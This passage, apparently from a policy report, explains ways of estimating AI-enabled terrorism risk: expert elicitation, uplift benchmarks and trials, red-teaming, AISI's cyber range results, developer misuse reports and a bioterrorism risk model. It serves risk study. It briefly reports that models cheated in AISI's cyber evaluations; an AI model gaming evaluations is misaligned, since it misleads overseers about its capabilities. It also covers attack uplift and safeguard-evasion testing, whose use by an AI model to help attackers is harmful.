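The Delphi method is among the best-known ways to gather expert estimates. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and arguments, the experts revise their estimates, and the process continues for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The repetition clears up misunderstandings, such as two people using different definitions of an attack. But experts who have all read the same reports may converge on the same error, so their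 agreement doesn't prove that their estimates are accurate.

An organiser can test experts' accuracy by asking them questions with known answers. Well-calibrated experts are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, and nine out of ten of their 90% credible intervals contain the true value. Another measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, which is better than the 0.16 scored by one who gave it 60%.

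Scores like these are a poor way to tell good forecasters of rare events from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance this year and another gives it 1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both close to perfect. Even with 200 forecasts about unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 1%, there is a 13% chance that none will happen. Organisers therefore have to test experts on more common events and hope that the skill carries over.

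The experts' answers also need combining, and the method used can matter more than which experts are chosen. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of an attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%.

| Way of pooling | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 4.3% |
| Median | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.4% |

The average is about ten times the other two results, almost entirely because of the fifth expert's estimate. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure for calculating expected deaths, and the median leaves out a one-in-five chance that the danger is very large. If the fifth expert misread the question, the median is much better. An organiser can also give more weight to experts who did well on the test questions, but this helps only if those questions resemble the real one.

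Touzet and colleagues recommend showing the disagreement among experts. They use a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, which runs from naming a hazard (level 0), through worst cases, upper bounds and best estimates, to a full risk curve (level 4) and a family of curves (level 5). The distance between the curves in a family shows how far the experts disagree. For the five experts above, a minister would see that four expect an attack at most once a century and one expects it every five years, which is more useful than the single figure of 4.3%.

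### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise of this kind, and it covered AI as a whole. In a three-round Delphi study, 272 experts judged 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk within their own field, the experts divided probability among five levels of severity. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

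If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They gave the category that includes cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), or 12% if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

The interval of 15.1% to 27.5% covers uncertainty about the panel's average. It doesn't show that the true risk probably lies in that range, and Saeri and colleagues recognise this by describing their figures as summaries of belief. The 21% also isn't the chance of a million deaths, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count too. And since the figures are averages, a minority of experts with very high estimates could have raised them, as the fifth expert did in the example.

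Combining the 24 figures into an overall probability would also be a mistake. If the risks were independent, 18 at 10% and six at 5% would imply an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they didn't ask for a joint probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. Some categories also overlap, so a single attack might count under two of them.

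The panel's estimates may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues also cite research on long-range forecasting in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on shorter-term questions. Superforecasters may be less swayed by alarming stories, or they may know too little about the technology to see what has changed.

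The panel's estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which Saeri and colleagues regard as broad agreement. But a tenfold difference is large for setting policy, since it separates a 2% chance of catastrophe from a 20% chance. Events in the next year or two won't show which estimates are right either, because a 21% chance over five years is only about 4.6% a year if the rate is constant.

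Officials have both overestimated and underestimated rare events. American leaders after 2001 expected far deadlier terrorist weapons than appeared, while the British advice on coronaviruses put the possible deaths at only 100. Two famous mistakes can't show which kind of error is more common, and people remember mistakes better than accurate warnings.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Some exercises describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. They need no past cases, and planners can use them to find out whether they have the staff, powers and equipment to cope.

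*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) builds scenarios from pairs of opposites. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the pairs are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts alone or waits for human approval. These give eight combinations, including some that a planner might not have thought of. The method treats all eight alike, so a government that prepared equally for each could spend most of its money on combinations that will never occur.

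*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) goes part of the way towards estimating how more wars outside direct great-power conflict would affect catastrophic terrorism. It rates changes in the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity in words. It considers it "likely or probable" that more such wars would raise the expected harm. For one route, the use of AI to coordinate attackers, it rates a rise in each of the three factors as a "realistic possibility", with low confidence. These phrases express how likely the risk is to rise, but not whether it would rise by 1% or tenfold.

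US insurers have estimated the consequences of a hypothetical attack without anyone having to say how likely it was. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, they have had to calculate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the time and the wind, so insurers could make a detailed estimate.

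Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this exercise to AI and add the missing probabilities. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The teams would repeat this regularly so that more events were imagined before they happened. Keeping the teams apart is sensible, because a writer who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is badly placed to judge its probability. But the underwriters would have no more past cases than anyone else, so they would still need the methods above for their estimates. Their total would also leave out events nobody had imagined, which Kaplan and Garrick tried to cover with a category called "other".

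The scenarios people imagine depend on what they already worry about. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should hire experts in conventional terrorist attacks and treat these attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Scenarios limited to exotic weapons would leave out the attacks that terrorists already know how to carry out.

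### Predicting how the first attack will happen

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what led to it. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their co-authors use this method to examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

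Casper explained the reasoning in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which are the thresholds in California's SB 53. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model. People can use closed models only through the developer's service. He argues that developers can strongly protect closed models by combining training, filters and user monitoring, but that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

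Casper's forecast is more useful than an ordinary story because it would be wrong if the first major attack came through a closed model with the best available safeguards. Developers and governments can also act on it now, by concentrating on the models it identifies as most dangerous, without agreeing on the annual probability of an attack.

The forecast will be hard to test, however. It describes how an attack would happen if there were one, so years without an attack would neither support nor contradict it. Casper thinks that something will eventually happen and that there are credible risks within months or a year or two, but he doesn't give a date by which the absence of an attack would prove him wrong. If an attack did happen, investigators would have to decide how much help from AI makes it "AI-enabled", and they might not be able to find out which model the attackers used.

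Even a clear case would provide only one data point. Suppose Casper's view implies a 90% chance that the first major attack involves an open-weight or poorly safeguarded model, and a sceptic puts it at 50%. An attack of that kind would favour Casper's view by only 1.8 to 1, while an attack through a well-protected closed model would favour the sceptic's by 5 to 1.

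## How is the help a model gives an attacker measured?

Researchers can study uplift before any attack happens by testing a model, asking experts to probe it, or comparing people who have access to it with people who don't. Developers can also look for criminals among their own users. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with the furthest from real harm.

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves out |
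|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | What a model knows, and so what attackers could learn | Whether anyone can act on the answers |
| Task benchmark | Whether a model can complete one step of an attack | The other steps, and usually the defenders |
| Expert red-teaming | Which steps a model helps with | A comparison with people who lack the model |
| Randomised trial | The change in people's chance of completing a step | How many people would try, and who would stop them |
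| Simulated network | The chance that an attack succeeds against given defences | How attackers choose targets, and how staff respond |
| Reports of misuse | Who attempts attacks, and how | Misuse that nobody noticed |

An assessor can learn little about consequence from any of these, apart from the occasional report that records what an attacker stole.

### Questions and tasks

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, reports that the model scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.22. A high score doesn't show how much a model helps, because a novice still has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one.

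In a task benchmark, the model has to complete a piece of work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that this OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges, but none at the hardest level. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The new model's 38% success rate depends on which challenges Irregular chose, so it isn't the chance that the model would complete a step of a real attack. If the benchmark had included another 100 easy challenges and the model had solved them all, it would have scored 57%. The rise from 34 to 86 is better evidence, because both models faced the same challenges.

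Test conditions also affect the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that models can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a tight limit can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate their scores.

### Experts as testers

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how much the model helps. Anthropic asks them to rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). More than a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic's April 2026 system card. Their median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists rated it 3, and none of the experts rated it 4.

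The experts' comments can help an analyst decide which steps of a causal model to revise. The experts praised the AI model's ability to summarise research across several fields, and criticised its needlessly complicated plans and overconfident guesses. The ratings are less informative. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, so the average of 2 matches none of their ratings.

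Red-teamers also have to guess what they would have achieved without the model. In a defensive exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team attempted the task without it.

### Trials on paper

An uplift study measures this help by comparing the results of people who have the model with those of people who don't. In a randomised trial, chance decides which volunteers get the model, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

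RAND published an early study of this kind in January 2024. Twelve teams of three people planned a hypothetical biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been significant, and the models' safeguards blocked some requests. The study is now useful mainly as a precedent, because its models are long out of date.

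*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with models from 2025. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, answered hard questions or completed computer-based tasks with either several models or the internet alone. Ten alternated between the two conditions, and the researchers randomly assigned the other 47 to one. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure and its 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 are odds ratios. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with the models.

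Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more practised users might have gained more.

Anthropic's trial for Mythos Preview involved people with more training, biologists who had PhDs but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures and the Opus group 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but the size of the difference is very uncertain because the internet-only group had just six people.

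Every protocol contained at least one critical failure, so the trial does not directly measure how much the chance of success rose. A modest fall in the average number of failures could accompany a large proportional rise in that chance. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 failures would imply a 0.03% chance of avoiding all of them, and an average of 4.3 would imply a 0.7% chance, about 27 times as high. Both chances are too small for a trial of this size to detect. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

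### Trials in the laboratory

To find out whether a model helps people do the physical work, researchers have to put novices in a laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small pilot in 2025 with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Those with a model tended to do better, but with only ten people the difference could easily have been luck.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the frontier models of the time, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

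Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were known, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners learn manual techniques more easily by watching someone.

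These results surprised most of the 77 forecasters surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would succeed. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The virologists knew the work best, yet their median forecast for the model group was almost eight times the actual rate, which is a reason to be careful with estimates from forecasters of what novices can do. There were only 17 virologists, so this is weak evidence about specialists in general.

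### What a null result can rule out

A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. The interval in the Active Site trial extends to a 2.62-fold increase, so the results are compatible with a model that raises novices' success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. They are much less compatible with a fivefold increase.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Researchers would need more than 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

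Rare successes are even harder to detect. Suppose a model enables 1% of novices to do something that none could do before. A group of 77 novices would contain no successes 46% of the time, but that 1% would still matter if thousands of people were trying.

The volunteers also differed from real attackers. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better or work for longer than eight weeks. But Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

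Such results also become outdated quickly. Righetti, who helped run the trial, notes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti proposes running one about every six months and relying on quicker benchmarks in between. This would work for a developer that can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, but not for one that has already published the model's weights.

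In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year. There is no equally direct measure for laboratory work, but a limit derived from the models of mid-2025 is very weak evidence about those of December 2026.

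### A hardened network with nobody watching

Testers can simulate a whole cyberattack more easily than a whole biological one. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building its own simulated networks, or cyber ranges, because the usual hacking puzzles were too simple and seldom included the monitoring that real defenders use. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range, did not plant a route for an attacker to find, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

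On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so one model's failure gave no assurance that the next would also fail. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

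Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so this isn't the chance that it could break into a randomly chosen company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that limit what the test shows about defended targets:

- Automated protection was running on the computers, but no security team or AI system was there to investigate and respond.
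- A set-up error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. An outside attacker would first have had to get that far.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, unlike those of most organisations.
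- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. To calculate uplift, an assessor would need to know how often skilled people get through Zero Energy without AI.

In a risk model, the result belongs in the estimate of vulnerability, as the chance that an attacker succeeds when they already have some access and nobody is trying to stop them. The chances of gaining that access and of evading an alert security team need separate estimates. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security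 practices his agency commonly sees.

### Misuse that developers have caught

Developers' threat reports describe real attackers and victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal data-theft and extortion group, took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

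Anthropic assesses uplift in these cases by speed, scale and depth, and concludes that individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Its investigators saw the attackers' work in detail, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they had no comparison group. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale, and some of these thefts would probably have happened without AI.

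The cases also don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new. Anthropic also analysed a broader set of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This is better evidence of how people misuse the models than of how many do. The total would be about 1,700 if Anthropic caught half of all such accounts, but almost 17,000 if it caught one in 20.

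The reports are more ambiguous about biology than about cyberattacks. The biological cases involved researchers whose work could have had dangerous uses, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmful and beneficial research are often difficult to tell apart. David Stiefel argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the September report settles whether anyone would try to misuse AI. That is true of cyberattacks, but an assessor shouldn't count these biological cases as attempted attacks without evidence of intent.

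Only one of the September cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. The number may be this low because the safeguards worked, because fewer attackers had access to the models, or because Anthropic missed other cases.

### From measured ability to usable help

A test with the safeguards off measures what a model could do for an attacker, which may be much more than the public version will do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, have identical weights, so an assessor who tested only the weights would give both the same score. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reports that Fable 5's scores fall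 to about those of the older Opus 4.8 in areas where its safety classifiers intervene.

This reduction is difficult to measure. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But real attackers may make different requests and try more often. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards of the time. That trial tested older models and only covered biology, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's figures.

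Safeguards do less for models that anyone can download. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling access, and testing it before release. Monitoring and access control don't work on a downloaded copy, but filtering still has some effect, because the model never learns the material. AISI found filtering effective in open-weight models that work with proteins, but warned that further training might undo the protection.

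Open-weight models, which people can download, also limit how long a closed model's safeguards can hold back an ability. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

Suppose a closed model without safeguards would add 25 successful attacks a year, and its safeguards prevent 20 of them. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months and criminals switch to it immediately, the safeguards will have prevented ten attacks and will prevent no more. An assessor who assumed they would keep preventing 20 a year would underestimate the risk. The delay could still reduce later attacks if defenders used the closed model during those six months to help fix their weaknesses. According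 to The Decoder, AISI thinks defenders should treat the gap this way.

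## How is the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack estimated?

Nobody can safely rehearse a biological attack from start to finish, so assessors have to combine estimates of its parts. Righetti does this for one kind of attack, an epidemic that a "lone wolf" starts on purpose. He defines a lone wolf as one to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as a contagious outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

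The model multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of that group who could also manage everything else, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

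Righetti estimates the quantities for three groups and adds up the results. The groups are people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and other people with enough money. The table shows his estimates for STEM graduates before accounting for the AI advances he considers later.

| Quantity | Main evidence | Central estimate | 90% interval |
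|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | Degree records and wealth surveys | 20 million | 10–40 million |
| L: laboratory success | Expert surveys and judgement | 1% | 0.1–4% |
| O: operational success | Records of other plots and crimes, and judgement | 26% | 10–70% |
| R: attempts | Past cases, rates of other violence, and judgement | 0.03 per million people a year | 0.003–0.3 |
| E: escalation | Private conversations with experts | 20% | 10–40% |
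| D: deaths | Records of natural epidemics | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million |

The chain is much shorter than the 17-stage tree in DHS's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, and Righetti publishes the absolute totals that DHS left out.

### How many people could do it?

The number of people is the best-documented quantity. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology PhDs a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 year groups rather than the 45 of working age, because earlier classes were smaller and old skills go out of date. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share with enough savings and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world, which gives about 87,000. He rounds this to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

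Experts disagree far more about laboratory success. Sceptics emphasise tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. They argue that a beginner with perfect instructions would still fail, because experiments go wrong in ways that people learn to recognise only through experience. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult, failed repeatedly to make biological weapons in the 1990s before it turned to nerve gas.

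Other experts answer that many of the sceptics' cases date from the 1980s and 1990s. Techniques have become simpler since then, training is easier to find, and some beginners learn much faster than others. Righetti sides with earlier reviews that judged the work difficult but not impossible for non-experts.

Righetti's figures reflect disagreement between expert estimates. One panel of 12 experts had given highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of success, while a later survey implied about 11% for biology PhDs, and Righetti chose 20%. For STEM graduates, the panel's range was 0–5% and the survey implied about 1%, which he adopted. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has since found that few novices succeed with or without a model, but it covered only some of the necessary work.

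Righetti also compared L with error rates in other skilled jobs. If a procedure has 100 actions and a novice has an 8% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 0.02%. With a 4% error rate, it is 1.7%, about 70 times as high. The calculation ignores second attempts, so it is a poor estimate of L, but it helps explain how modest disagreements about a novice's skill can lead experts to vastly different estimates of the chance of success.

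Righetti also expects many would-be attackers to give up, estimating that of those who put in a month's work, 32% would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. Based on the survey's medians, the few STEM graduates who persist for at least a year account for 63% of all successes by STEM graduates. To raise L by much, an AI model would therefore have to help the larger number who would otherwise stop within about six months.

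Estimates of operational success can draw on some records of past attempts. In a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of 581 (45%) succeeded. Attempts by individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 cases (26%), and those by individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 (21%). These rates may be too high because failed attempts are less likely to be noticed.

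Righetti also looked at less closely related cases. Only two of 32 post-war plots against American presidents injured the target (6%), whereas 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded (78%). He treats these rates as lower and upper limits. The wide gap between them leaves a lot to judgement, and the report's estimates are inconsistent. For STEM graduates, the estimate is 50% in the discussion, 26% in the detailed table and 33% in the executive summary.

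### How many people would try?

Biological terrorism killed nine people worldwide between 1970 and 2019, including the five victims of the anthrax letters. Some experts conclude that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Most terrorists seek attention or political change, and bombs are an easier way to get either. A contagious disease could also kill the attacker's own supporters.

The reply is that the risk model requires only a very small number of people to want this. Righetti points to apocalyptic and misanthropic ideologies whose followers might welcome an epidemic, and notes that someone who acts alone has fewer allies to protect from it. An attacker might also choose the method because nobody has used it before.

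The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how often people pursue biological agents. Righetti starts with 13 recorded cases of people who pursued such agents (excluding toxins) between 1993 and 2024. If about half had a STEM degree, that is 6.5 cases among 21 million people over 30 years, or 0.01 per million people a year. Few of the 13 wanted an epidemic, but other attempts may have gone unrecorded, and Righetti assumes these two errors roughly cancel out. The undercount could be large. For one toxin, public records show about 0.3 American cases a year, while some specialists told him the true number of people with such intentions was above ten.

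He also compares the rate with that of plots to kill American presidents. The main text puts that rate at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, which is more than 30 times too high and appears to be a slip. An appendix gives the correct rate of one plot per 400 million person-years. An average of 175 million adults over almost 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in that time is one per 430 million.

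The model's rate for STEM graduates is 0.03 per million each year, or one person in 33 million, which lies between the two comparisons. The appendix gives a much lower overall figure of one in a billion, with a 90% interval from one in five billion to one in 50 million.

The rates can also be checked by comparing the number of attempts they imply with the number on record. If the rates apply to everyone in the three groups, they imply between two and three serious attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 in 30 years, nearly all of them failures. The database has 13. Either most attempts leave no trace, or the rates are too high, or they apply only to people skilled enough to succeed, who may be more willing to try.

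### What would happen after a release?

The public can do little to check the escalation estimate because Righetti withholds details that could help an attacker. He multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Experts in the survey split into two camps over whether such a virus exists, so almost none of them hold a view close to the average.

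He bases his estimate of deaths on the record of natural epidemics, which is long but dominated by a few extreme events. Most of the sources he consulted imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

### Working through the numbers

The calculation for biology PhDs starts with 150,000 people. Of these, 20% (30,000) could make a virus, and 65% of those (19,500) could also manage the operation. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the chance that one of them attacks is about 0.59% a year. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.12%. The table repeats the calculation for the other groups and compares the totals with Righetti's simulation, which drew values from each range 100,000 times.

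| Group | People | Able to carry out an attack | Annual chance of an attack | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 19,500 | 0.59% | 0.12% |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 52,000 | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| Others | 200 million | 26,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| Total | 220 million | 97,500 | 0.77% | 0.15% |
| Simulated median | – | 89,000 | 1% | 0.15% |

Without further help from AI, the PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people and account for about three-quarters of the risk.

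Righetti's summary tables label O as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", but the text defines it as the percentage who succeed, and the numbers fit the text. His detailed table has 33,000 PhDs who would succeed in the laboratory and 22,000 who would also succeed operationally, which is about 65%. If 65% were stopped, fewer than 12,000 would remain. Anyone who repeated the calculation using the label's definition would get a similar total, a 0.83% annual chance of an attack instead of 0.77%, but would wrongly conclude that STEM graduates were a greater danger than PhDs.

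The expected deaths don't match so well. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 a year, but the simulated median is 2,000, mainly because some of the central estimates are closer to means than to medians. On a lognormal curve, which Righetti uses for several of the quantities, a 90% range of 0.1 million to 10 million deaths has a median of 1 million but a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull the mean up. Calculating medians from the ranges for PhDs in the same way gives about 126,000 people, 16% and 63%. The annual chance of an attack is then 0.38%, close to the 0.35% that Righetti reports for the group.

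Even true medians for the three groups wouldn't add up to the median of the total. Righetti's simulated chances of an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the groups, which sum to 0.5%, but the simulated total is 1%. The total is higher because in many runs at least one group's chance is unusually high.

Righetti describes his headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year as expected deaths, but an expected value is a mean, and 2,000 is the median of his results. If those results follow a lognormal distribution with the interval he reports, their mean is about four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year.

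### What the AI scenario changes

Righetti's main scenario depends on two test results. In a randomised trial, AI would have to enable an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus within three months. Expert judges would also have to rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He then estimates the risk before any new safeguards:

| Estimate | Without these AI advances | With them |
|---|---|---|
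| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The ranges are 90% credible intervals. The two estimates of the chance of an epidemic depend on the same unknown rates of intent and escalation, so if one is near the top of its range, the other probably is too. Their ranges can therefore overlap, as they do here, even if AI very likely makes a difference.

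The trial result directly changes only one number, the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, which rises from 1% to 11%. Righetti makes the other changes by judgement. He doubles the success rate of PhDs to 40% and raises that of other people to 1%. He also doubles the rate at which people without a PhD make attempts, because better odds might tempt more of them. He leaves O unchanged because, although AI would help with planning, the extra people who got through the laboratory stage would be less capable on average. Recomputing the chance of an epidemic after each change shows how much each judgement adds.

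| Change, added to those above | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success rises to 40%, other people's to 1% | 0.68% |
| People without a PhD attempt attacks twice as often | 1.13% |

The measured uplift alone would triple the risk. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the assumption about motives, which a laboratory trial can't test. In Righetti's own simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if STEM graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

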